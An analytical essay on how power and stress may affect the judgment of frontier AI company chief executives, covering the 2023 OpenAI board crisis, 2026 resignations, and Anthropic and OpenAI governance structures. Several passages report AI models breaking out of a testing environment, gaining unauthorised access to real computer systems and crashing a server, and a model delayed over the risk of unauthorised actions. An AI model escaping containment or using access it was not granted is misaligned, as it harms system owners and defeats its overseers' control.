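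Chief executives have made more high-stakes decisions than students and have been through fierce competition for their jobs, so they might avoid mistakes that students make. Political scientists have tested this idea more thoroughly than management researchers have, because many politicians and officials have agreed to take part in experiments.

For *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision problems to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens. The politicians made common reasoning errors at least as often as the citizens. They were more likely to continue a failing project because of the money already spent on it, and to keep a policy when it was described as the existing one. Their willingness to take risks also depended heavily on whether the same outcomes were described as gains or losses. An AI executive with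 the same tendency to continue failing projects would find it hard to abandon an expensive training run that had begun to look dangerous.

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer collected 162 cases in which researchers had tested the same experimental change on both an elite group and the public. For example, both groups might read about a foreign crisis, with some people in each group told that the enemy was stronger. In most cases, the effect of the change did not differ significantly between the two groups. Elites and the public held different opinions, but much of that gap came from characteristics such as age, sex and education rather than from experience in office.

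Kertzer's finding supports using studies of ordinary people to learn about leaders, with two reservations. Elite samples are often small, so a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. Few of the experiments varied power, so although they show that elites respond to information and wording as other people do, they don't show that elites respond to being put in charge as students do.

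Evidence from business suggests that experience doesn't cure overconfidence. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used years of surveys in which senior financial executives forecast American stock market returns. The executives gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the actual return, but only 36% of the ranges did. Their jobs involve financial forecasting, though few of them could have expected to predict the stock market well.

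Chief executives also tend to be much more optimistic and more tolerant of risk than the general population, as Graham, Harvey and Manju Puri found when they gave personality tests to more than a thousand of them for *Managerial Attitudes and Corporate Actions* (2013). So a reader might correctly predict from an experiment which way pressure or power would move a chief executive, but badly misjudge how optimistic or risk-tolerant she was to begin with.

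### Does power change people or reveal them?

If bosses are bolder than their staff, it may be because power made them bold (change), because bold people are more likely to become bosses (selection), or because power freed them to act on traits they already had (revelation). To separate these explanations, researchers need to measure the same people before and after some of them gain power.

Suppose that future executives score 6 out of 10 for boldness before promotion and 7 afterwards, while colleagues who are never promoted score 5 both times. Then

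gap after promotion (7 − 5) = gap before (6 − 5) + extra change since (1 − 0)

so half of the two-point gap is selection and half is change. If only those who were already bold became bolder, the change would look like revelation. Even this comparison could mislead if boards promote people who are already becoming bolder. Random assignment would solve that problem, but outside the laboratory the closest substitute is usually a near tie, such as a comparison of candidates who narrowly won an election with those who narrowly lost.

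Studies of this kind offer little evidence that organisations systematically promote unpleasant people. Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2020) measured students' personalities and, about 14 years later, how much power they had at work. Those who had been selfish, combative and manipulative had gained no more power than the others. Being more intimidating helped them, but being less generous and cooperative held them back.

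There is also some evidence that leadership changes people, and not always for the worse. *Can Becoming a Leader Change Your Personality?*, a 2021 paper by Wen-Dong Li and colleagues, found that employees who moved into leadership became more conscientious than similar employees who did not, apparently because the job demanded more of them. These were ordinary leadership jobs with superiors, so the result is weak evidence about a founder whom nobody can dismiss.

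There is also experimental support for the idea that power reveals character. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found that power made people more selfish if being moral was not central to how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it was. This fits Sabey's comparison of power with caffeine, but it fits less well with Bendahan's game, in which honest people also gave in to temptation. Perhaps character has more influence on how leaders behave at first and temptation has more influence later, but neither experiment tested that directly.

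#### Dark traits among leaders

Psychologists use the term "dark traits" for narcissism (self-importance and a need for admiration), Machiavellianism (calculated exploitation of others) and psychopathy (callousness, often with impulsiveness). Everyone has these traits to some degree. They can coexist with sincere moral beliefs, so a founder's commitment to a good cause doesn't rule them out.

Karen Landay and colleagues combined studies of psychopathy and leadership in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019). People with more psychopathic tendencies were very slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective once they did. Emily Grijalva and colleagues (2015) found that narcissistic people were more likely to become leaders, mainly because they were outgoing. On average, narcissism was unrelated to how well they led.

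The evidence closest to AI companies comes from *It's All About Me* (2007), in which Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies. They estimated narcissism from signs such as the size of the executive's photograph in the annual report, how often the executive said "I" in interviews, and how much more the executive earned than the next-highest-paid executive. Companies with more narcissistic leaders made more and larger acquisitions. These companies' results varied more but were no better or worse on average. However, a large photograph and a large salary may be signs of power rather than narcissism, so the study doesn't fully separate the effects of personality from those of power.

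Founders are the hardest case because the reassuring findings about promotion may not apply to them. Investors still choose which founders to fund, and may prefer confident ones. If selection explains most of a founder's boldness, investors and directors could have seen it before handing over control, but a careful check at that point would miss boldness that came later from holding power.

### How confident one can be about each effect

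In the table, "high" means evidence from executives agrees with other evidence. "Moderate" means several studies agree but few involve executives, and "low" means results conflict, a large replication failed or the cause is unclear.

| Claimed effect | Kind of evidence | Consistency | Confidence for chief executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff withhold concerns and flatter the boss | Interviews, surveys of executives, experiments on rank | Good, but nobody knows how often it happens | High |
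| Many executives are overconfident | Market forecasts, stock options, press portrayals | Good, though low ability explains part of it | High |
| Power itself causes that overconfidence | Short experiments, comparisons of founders with hired executives | Same direction, but selection could explain the company data | Low to moderate |
| Power reduces advice taking | Experiments, ratings by co-workers and subordinates | Mostly agrees; the effect is modest | Moderate |
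| Power increases selfish behaviour | Games with real money, manager diaries | Fairly good, but depends on character | Moderate |
| Power increases risk-taking | Questionnaires, paid gambles, company records | Conflicting | Low |
| Power reduces trust | Trust games, imagined favours | Conflicting; weaker partners also trust less | Low |
| Power makes rivals look more threatening | Imagined crises, elite interviews, documents | Mixed, with small effects | Low |
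| Power makes it harder to see another person's view | Student experiments | A large replication found no effect | Low |
| The risk of losing power increases stress | Hormone and heart measurements, executives' death rates | Good | High |
| Insecure power increases distrust and mistreatment of staff | Imagined scenarios, surveys of leaders | Mostly agrees; cause and effect are unclear in the surveys | Moderate |
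| Acute stress makes it harder to keep many facts in mind | Dozens of experiments | Fairly good; larger effects on hard tasks | Moderate |
| Acute stress increases risk-taking | Dozens of experiments | Conflicting | Low |

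## The decisions AI leaders face, and what the record shows

No study has measured the judgment of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, or any other head of a frontier AI company. The only evidence is the public record of what these leaders have done and said, along with documents that colleagues wrote and journalists obtained. This evidence cannot establish the psychological cause of a leader's conduct. A chief executive who launches a model against her safety team's advice may be overconfident, afraid of a rival or better informed than the team, and outsiders cannot tell which from the launch alone. Journalists also report quarrels and resignations far more often than meetings in which a leader listened and changed her mind, so the record is a poor guide to how often either happens.

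The record is still useful for checking whether the situations psychologists study arise in AI companies, and whether leaders have done things that are hard to reconcile with the findings.

### Releasing or pausing a model

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit worth 2 units and, with probability p, also causes harm worth 100. On average, the release is worth

value = 2 − 100 × p

If the true risk is 3%, releasing the model loses 1 unit on average. A chief executive who believes the risk is 1% expects to gain 1 unit, so she releases it. She is not unusually willing to take risks, and would hold the model back if she thought the risk was above 2%, where the benefit equals the expected harm.

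Her mistake changes the decision only when her estimate and the true risk fall on opposite sides of 2%. If her estimate is always a third of the true risk, she decides wrongly when the true risk is between 2% and 6%. Below 2%, she is right to release, and above 6%, her estimate also exceeds 2%, so she doesn't release.

Good advice might correct her estimate, depending on how much weight she gives it. Suppose she starts at 1% and her safety team correctly says 5%. In See and colleagues' coin experiment, people who had recalled lacking power gave advice a weight of 0.28. With that weight, her estimate rises to 2.12% and she holds the model back. People who had recalled having power gave advice a weight of 0.19. With that weight, her estimate rises only to 1.76%, and she releases a model that loses 3 units on average. If the team says 3%, she releases the model with either weight. The gap between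 the two groups changes her decision only when the team's figure is between about 4.6% and 6.3%, so an effect of that size would change few launches, though it would matter a great deal in those.

The studies give some reason to expect powerful people to underestimate risks, but little reason to expect them to enjoy taking risks. Yet the heads of the leading AI companies openly say that the race between them is dangerous. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the resignation, reports that Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, then set out how Anthropic would go on developing AI. Amodei has also called for the industry to slow down, and Altman has backed the idea (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits,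 urges nuclear-style safeguards*), but both companies went on developing new models.

These statements are evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that having power keeps leaders from seeing the danger. A narrower version could still be true: a chief executive could think the race as a whole is dangerous and still be too optimistic about her own company's part in it.

She could also call the race dangerous and approve every launch without contradicting herself. Twenty launches that each carry an independent 0.5% risk of disaster together carry nearly a 10% chance of at least one. In the example, each launch gains 1.5 units on average, so she would approve all twenty. That conclusion depends on how bad the harm is. If the harm is human extinction and she counts it as 10,000 units rather than 100, each launch loses 48 units on average.

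Public warnings may also differ from private beliefs. The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes that sceptics think the companies issue warnings partly to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon, who had given up his stake in Anthropic, wrote that the fears were sincere and not a "marketing stunt". He could speak from experience about researchers he had worked with, but had less chance to learn what chief executives think.

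#### Why a leader who sees the risk might still launch

The table gives three reasons for releasing the same model. In each case the true risk is 3%, and society would be better off without the release if nothing else changed.

| Why she releases it | Calculation | What she expects to gain |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the risk is only 1% | 2 − 0.01 × 100 | 1 |
| She knows the risk is 3%, but her company would suffer only a tenth of the harm | 2 − 0.03 × 10 | 1.7 |
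| She knows the risk is 3%, but thinks her launch will replace a rival's model with a 5% risk | (2 − 0.03 × 100) − (2 − 0.05 × 100) | 2 |

Only the leader who thinks the risk is 1% has misjudged it. The leader whose company escapes most of the harm is responding to incentives. OpenAI and Anthropic both have strong incentives. The Associated Press reports that they are preparing to sell shares to the public while competing with each other and with Chinese companies.

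The argument about replacing a rival's model resembles one that Coxon attributes to his former colleagues. In Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon says that researchers see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. In the example, the argument works only if her launch keeps the rival's model off the market. If the rival launches anyway, the public still faces the rival's 5% risk, and her launch makes things worse by 1 unit. Companies often answer a competitor's launch with one of their own, so a leader who relies on this argument should be able to explain why the rival would hold back.

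Outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons explains a particular launch. A private estimate of the risk, written before the launch, would help distinguish a misjudgment from the other two reasons.

#### A model that OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the chance that it would do things nobody had authorised. Constantin reports that the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests.

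One would expect the opposite from a company whose leaders ignore experts. But OpenAI announced the delay one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when technology companies faced pressure over misuse of their models, so the decision may also have been politically useful. Jain's statement doesn't show who made the decision or whether anyone had to persuade Altman. Leaders may also find a failed test easier to accept than a colleague's opinion, especially if the company set the passing mark in advance.

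### Trusting rivals and colleagues

The research gives only weak reason to expect a chief executive to be unusually distrustful, and somewhat stronger reason if her board might dismiss her. But in the best-known conflict over trust at an AI company, the central question was whether others could trust the chief executive.

#### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave almost no details. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Within five days OpenAI agreed to bring him back. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

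The board had the formal authority to dismiss Altman but not the power to make his dismissal last, because employees and Microsoft could take away almost everything that made the company valuable.

The employees' letter is weaker evidence of trust in Altman than the number of signatures suggests. Many staff were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and they would have lost that money if the company had collapsed. At least two of the people who signed had doubts about him. Fortune (2025), citing the journalist Karen Hao, reports that in 2023 the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told staff she didn't feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who removed Altman, said he didn't think Altman should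 have "the finger on the button". Sutskever also publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. He and Murati may have changed their minds about Altman, or decided that the company's collapse would be worse than his return.

OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate Altman's dismissal, and in March 2024 the company published a summary of the firm's findings. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. It found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between Altman and the old board, rather than from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer its concerns, and that his conduct did not require his removal. Altman said he should have handled a dispute with a former director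 "with more grace and care".

That finding describes a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors but doesn't settle who was right. Trust can break down because a chief executive misleads his directors, because they misread him, or because the two sides disagree about what he owes them. The company never published the full report, and the board that commissioned it had replaced the board whose decision was under review.

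A board that fires a chief executive also has power and may be under stress. The old board's haste looks like the premature decisions that Keinan saw in students who expected electric shocks, but the directors had a practical reason to act quickly and in secret. If Altman had learned of the plan, he could have rallied staff and investors before the firing, which is roughly what happened after it.

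#### The memos that The New Yorker reported

On 6 April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into whether Altman could be trusted. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) says the investigation relied on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, which the reporters described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some directors had regarded these documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted with his role. According to Tech Brew, the material included more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at OpenAI, and the investigation alleged that Altman had repeatedly neglected safety commitments he had publicly championed.

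Altman called the article "incendiary" in a blog post four days later. The Decoder reports that he also admitted to past mistakes in the post.

Documents written at the time are usually better evidence than memories, because hindsight hasn't reshaped them. But a file of someone's alleged deceptions leaves out the times they told the truth. Sutskever and Amodei also both left to found competing AI companies, so each now has an interest in how the public sees Altman. Their notes may still be accurate, but a careful reader would check individual incidents against other witnesses rather than rely on the length of the notes.

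Even if every allegation were true, they would not show that power had changed Altman. The reported memos concern a period when he was already in charge, and there would need to be similar evidence about how he behaved before he led anything. Competition could also explain the alleged conduct on safety commitments. OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory and became a company that needs enormous sums for computing. A leader can sincerely make a promise at a nonprofit laboratory and later break it under commercial pressure. People who relied on the promise would still have good reason to trust that leader less.

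#### Do the companies fear each other too much?

If Pomeroy's findings about states apply to companies, the leaders of powerful AI companies may see their rivals as more threatening than they are. Coxon offers a small piece of evidence for this in an interview with Mills (2026), *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He said it sometimes felt as if there was "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help people justify pushing ahead.

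That is one person's impression after four months at Anthropic, and he was describing a mood rather than what any leader believed. Anthropic and OpenAI are also real rivals. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a competing company, and each company would gain customers if the other slowed down. A leader who expects her rival to keep racing may just be forecasting accurately.

The same leaders have also said things that suggest some willingness to cooperate. Altman publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down, even though Amodei is a competitor who had written critical notes about him. But a public endorsement carries little risk. Delaying a model before knowing whether the rival will do the same would be the equivalent of sending money in the trust game.

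### Handling dissent

The studies of advice and silence suggest that a powerful leader will give objections too little weight, and that employees who depend on her will keep many objections to themselves. Yet some researchers at the frontier AI companies criticise their employers loudly and in public.

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge executives and influence company policy. More than 1,000 employees at leading AI companies signed a petition called "pacing the frontier". After some researchers criticised a political group that campaigns for the AI industry, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give the group another $25 million. Employees say they helped push OpenAI towards working with state lawmakers, and the company has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill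 in California.

These researchers can speak up because their employers need them. The best are so scarce that companies have offered some of them pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a researcher who can find another job within days has little to fear from an angry boss. The employees Milliken interviewed felt they had more to lose. We can therefore learn little from a few outspoken stars about junior staff or people whose skills are easier to find, and employees who say nothing don't appear in news reports.

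OpenAI explains its change of policy differently. A spokesperson told Curi that the company has "a lot of debate" internally and regards that as good, but that its positions depend on what it sees in its own technology. Other sources told her that executives were adapting to a political backlash and hoped to shape rules they now regard as inevitable. If so, the researchers may have succeeded mainly because the company had other reasons to do what they asked.

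OpenAI also fired three employees at the start of October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi treats this as a sign of how much dissent the company will tolerate. OpenAI said the three had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. A company that guards dangerous technology has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but a company that wants to silence critics could give the same reason. Outsiders can't tell which applies here without knowing what the three disclosed and to whom. Other employees can't tell either, so some may say less, whatever the company intended.

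#### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

Coxon, who was 27, had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. His posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to Stanciuc, Coxon thought the safety work at both companies could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop such powerful AI.

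He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about the future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His resignation therefore reflects a disagreement about where the race is leading, and is not evidence that Anthropic's leaders had ignored a particular warning.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He stayed at Anthropic, which he said was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

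Anthropic's leadership did not deny the danger or publicly disown Hubinger, and Amodei said he mostly agreed with Coxon. The weight of advice can't measure an exchange like this, because Amodei said his view was already close to Coxon's. They disagreed about what to do, since Coxon wanted to leave the race and Amodei wanted to stay in it and slow everyone down.

Amodei agreed with a critic and carried on, which has two possible explanations. The cynical one is that agreeing was a comfortable way to ignore the critic. The more sympathetic one is that he accepted the critic's facts but still thought, after honest reflection, that leaving the race would put less careful companies in front. He would act differently under each explanation if the argument for staying became weaker, for instance if rivals offered a pause that everyone could verify.

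Hubinger's figure is his personal estimate of the risk from all companies worldwide over a decade, not a forecast about any one model. He did not say how much of that risk comes from Anthropic, so the figure cannot be compared with the 2% break-even point in the release example.

#### David Robinson and the case for leaving

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in early October 2026 that he had quit. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this approach no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and several layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

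Robinson mainly blamed the company's habit of sprinting from one launch to the next, rather than anyone's psychology. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". If he is right, replacing a leader would achieve little unless the pace changed too. But the chief executive has a large say in the pace, so the company's habits may partly reflect its leader's judgment.

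OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models in use. A spokesperson also said the company was making sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. These answers address Robinson's complaint about care more than his complaint about speed, although OpenAI did delay the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week.

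Employees who resign, as Robinson and Coxon did, can bypass the chief executive and warn the public and lawmakers. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

Resignations also change who remains. Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 safety researchers would object to a risky launch, and 15 of those 30 resign. Objectors now make up about 18% of the remaining 85 researchers instead of 30%, so the chief executive hears less disagreement at the next meeting, even if she is just as willing to listen. If the people who leave are also the most outspoken, she will hear even less disagreement.

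Whether objectors do more good by leaving or staying depends on how the company's leader responds to internal dissent. They lose little influence by leaving if she rarely changes a decision because of it, but the public may lose a valuable check if their objections can stop a launch, as OpenAI says happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. Hubinger and Coxon agree about the danger but chose differently, and nobody has measured which choice had more effect.

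### Acting in a crisis

The research on stress suggests that a leader in a crisis is more likely to overlook something than to become reckless, and that her staff may defer to her more than usual.

#### The attacks on Altman's home

At 3:45 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It bounced off and hurt nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he had allegedly threatened to burn down. Two days later, two other people allegedly fired shots at the house from a car, though it is unclear whether Altman was their target. According to a federal complaint described in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the man accused of the first attack meant to kill Altman and carried a document that set out his opposition to AI and named other AI executives.

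Altman published his blog post within hours of the first attack. He wrote that fear and anxiety about AI are justified, called for a good-faith debate and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He linked the attack to The New Yorker's investigation, published earlier that week. Mother Jones (2026) quotes him as saying he had first brushed the article aside but was now angry and "thinking that I have underestimated the power of words".

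Mother Jones called the suggested link unsubstantiated. The writings that investigators attribute to the suspect predict that AI will cause human extinction, a fear that was widespread long before the article appeared. The article could still have influenced him, but no published evidence shows that it did.

The post alone can't show whether stress affected Altman's judgment. Stress may explain why he blamed a critic on thin evidence, since he wrote the post after a frightening night, probably with little sleep. But parts of it are careful and conciliatory, and most people would be angry if someone had firebombed their home. A chief executive facing damaging coverage also has a reason to draw attention to the harm that harsh words can do, whether or not he is under stress. Comparing the post with what Altman wrote about critical articles on ordinary days would help a little to separate these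 explanations.

Altman also says in the post that AI has a "ring of power" dynamic "and makes people do crazy things", as quoted in PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. The phrase comes from J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, in which a magic ring gives its owner power over others and gradually corrupts him. The Decoder describes the passage as a comparison with the power struggles in the AI industry.

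Altman's ring metaphor is stronger than the research supports. In Tolkien's story, the ring corrupts almost everyone who keeps it, but the experiments found modest average effects that depend on a person's character and on how secure the power is. There is also no evidence that knowing about the danger protects a leader from it. De Wit's reminders of responsibility made people more open to advice a few minutes later, but describing a whole industry's temptations is different from examining one's own.

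Physical danger could also affect a leader's judgment by isolating her, an effect the laboratory studies don't cover. After an attack, a company has good reason to restrict who can meet its chief executive and who knows where she will be. These precautions can cut her off from critics and junior staff, and Janis thought that isolation from outsiders made groupthink more likely. No report shows that this happened at OpenAI.

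#### The security incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic made a similar announcement, and the two came about a week apart. Both companies said they were pausing some of their evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

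Threat-rigidity theory suggests that a company in trouble will fall back on what it knows best, which for an AI company is building and launching models. Pausing tests and adding safeguards was more cautious than that. But stopping the activity that has just gone wrong is also standard after a security failure, and the theory barely covers responses that an organisation has prepared in advance.

The two companies had different leaders but responded in much the same way to much the same situation. This suggests that the situation explains more than the personality of either chief executive, although one company may have copied the other. The announcements describe what the companies decided, but not how many options the executives considered, whether engineers felt free to give bad news, or how quickly that news reached the top. The experiments on stress would be most useful for those questions.

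Robinson later cited OpenAI's failure to control its AI during testing as a reason he wanted more care. He was judging the period before the incident as much as the response to it. A company can respond sensibly to an emergency that better decisions in calmer months would have prevented.

#### Planning for a public revolt

Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies are privately preparing for public and political anger after an AI catastrophe, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026). They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water. It could come from AI agents that escape a company's internal tests or from a criminal who finds a new use for a public model. Many people in the industry told Curi they expect a major event within six to twelve months.

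OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios, but that it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

This kind of planning fits the research on stress. People who have compared their options while calm have less to work out when they are frightened and tired. But practice can backfire if it gives leaders one well-rehearsed response and the real event is different, the danger Staw and colleagues described.

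The benefit also depends on what the executives rehearse. Curi reports that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because companies want to influence the laws that politicians would pass after a disaster. Such planning would not help a chief executive decide in an emergency whether to shut down a model that millions of people depend on. The companies may have separate plans for that decision, which technical teams would normally write.

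The political planning could be self-protection by people who expect to be blamed. It could also be responsible, since legislators who have to act within days of a catastrophe will be under stress too, and may write better laws if they already understand the technology. Either way, executives who expect a serious accident within a year and continue to release models face the same question as the chief executive in the release example. They may think their own models add little to the danger, that their companies would bear only part of the harm, or that their rivals would otherwise take the lead. Their preparations show that they take the possibility of an accident seriously, but not which of these beliefs leads them to continue releasing models.

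## Who can overrule the head of an AI company

If a chief executive is about to release a dangerous model, somebody else has to be able to stop her. A board, trust or regulator can do so only if it has five things:

- **Information:** it learns of the danger before the release, and not only from the chief executive.
- **Independence:** its members don't owe her their seats, their income or their next job.
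- **Legal power:** it can halt the release or replace her.
- **Time:** its members can study the evidence and meet before the model is out.
- **Willingness to bear the cost:** they will act even if staff resign, investors sue or revenue falls.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but could not bear the cost of losing most of the staff.

That cost depends heavily on which power the overseer uses. Suppose a release would do 3 units of harm on average. Dismissing the chief executive prevents the harm if the dismissal lasts, but does a further 10 units of damage if the staff revolt and she returns. If s is the chance that the dismissal lasts, it is worth

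3 × s − 10 × (1 − s) = 13s − 10

so the directors should be at least 77% sure of winning before they try. A delay that costs 0.5 units is worthwhile if it has more than one chance in six of preventing the same harm. Directors who can only dismiss people will therefore let through many releases that they would have delayed if they could.

### Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. But Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form doesn't make directors accountable to anyone outside the company except its shareholders. Anthropic created the trust to fill that gap.

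Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how control is divided between the trust and the founders. The trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' share decides the other three.

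Dario Amodei doesn't control the founders' share alone, because any four of the seven founders can direct its vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority of founders agrees, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days. Amodei's co-founders are therefore a possible check on him, though they have worked with him for years and one of them, Daniela Amodei, is his sister.

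In 2023, the trust could elect only one of five directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). It can now elect four of seven, so it could in principle install a majority that would replace the chief executive. But Zinner notes that one of those four seats requires additional approval, so the trust can freely choose only three directors, one short of a majority.

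A vacant board seat can also give the chief executive the deciding vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the rules in force shortly before the listing. One of the four board seats filled by the trust had been vacant since May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. A vote on dismissing him would presumably count as a conflict, but a vote on delaying a model probably would not.

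The trust also cannot directly order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise and change the directors. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), says the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. He had seen no explicit rule that sends such decisions to the board.

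It is hard for outsiders to judge how well informed the trustees are. Before the listing, Anthropic had to give them advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. The four current trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, regards the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds could probably recognise a dishonest executive, but they would need help judging whether a safety test was adequate.

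Anthropic's trustees are formally independent and choose their own successors. However, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that he performed badly as a trustee, but if trustees can expect a senior post at the company, they have a reason not to antagonise its leaders. The trustees must also give the board's nominating committee advance notice of new appointments, and Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that this is allowed because Anthropic is exempt from the stock exchange's usual requirement for an independent committee.

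The trustees might lose a confrontation with the founders. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's staff could make the same threat and would also have votes. A long pause would also be expensive. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of the company's contractual commitments fall due within twelve months, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The share sale raised more than enough to cover this, so Anthropic could afford to pause for some months, but its commitments total roughly $900 billion.

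### OpenAI

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate ordinarily decides whether to release a model. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards, but doesn't make the final decision.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of an OpenAI model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them. On safety and security matters, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI accepted these conditions, set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), when it converted its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

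Under the agreement, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may also attend all meetings of the company's board, though he is not a member, and receives any safety information the board does. This would make it harder for a chief executive to give the board one account and the committee another, but it wouldn't help if a problem never reached the board.

The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the delays happened. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's leaders accept the committee's authority,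 or that the committee has asked only for delays that were easy for them to accept.

The attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026 exposed a larger gap. A power to stop releases could not have prevented the attack, because the models were still being tested. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that the test did not need to stop. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July after fixing a server that the models had crashed. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The committee is supposed to oversee development as well as release, but outsiders don't know whether anyone had told it about the earlier problems. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff.

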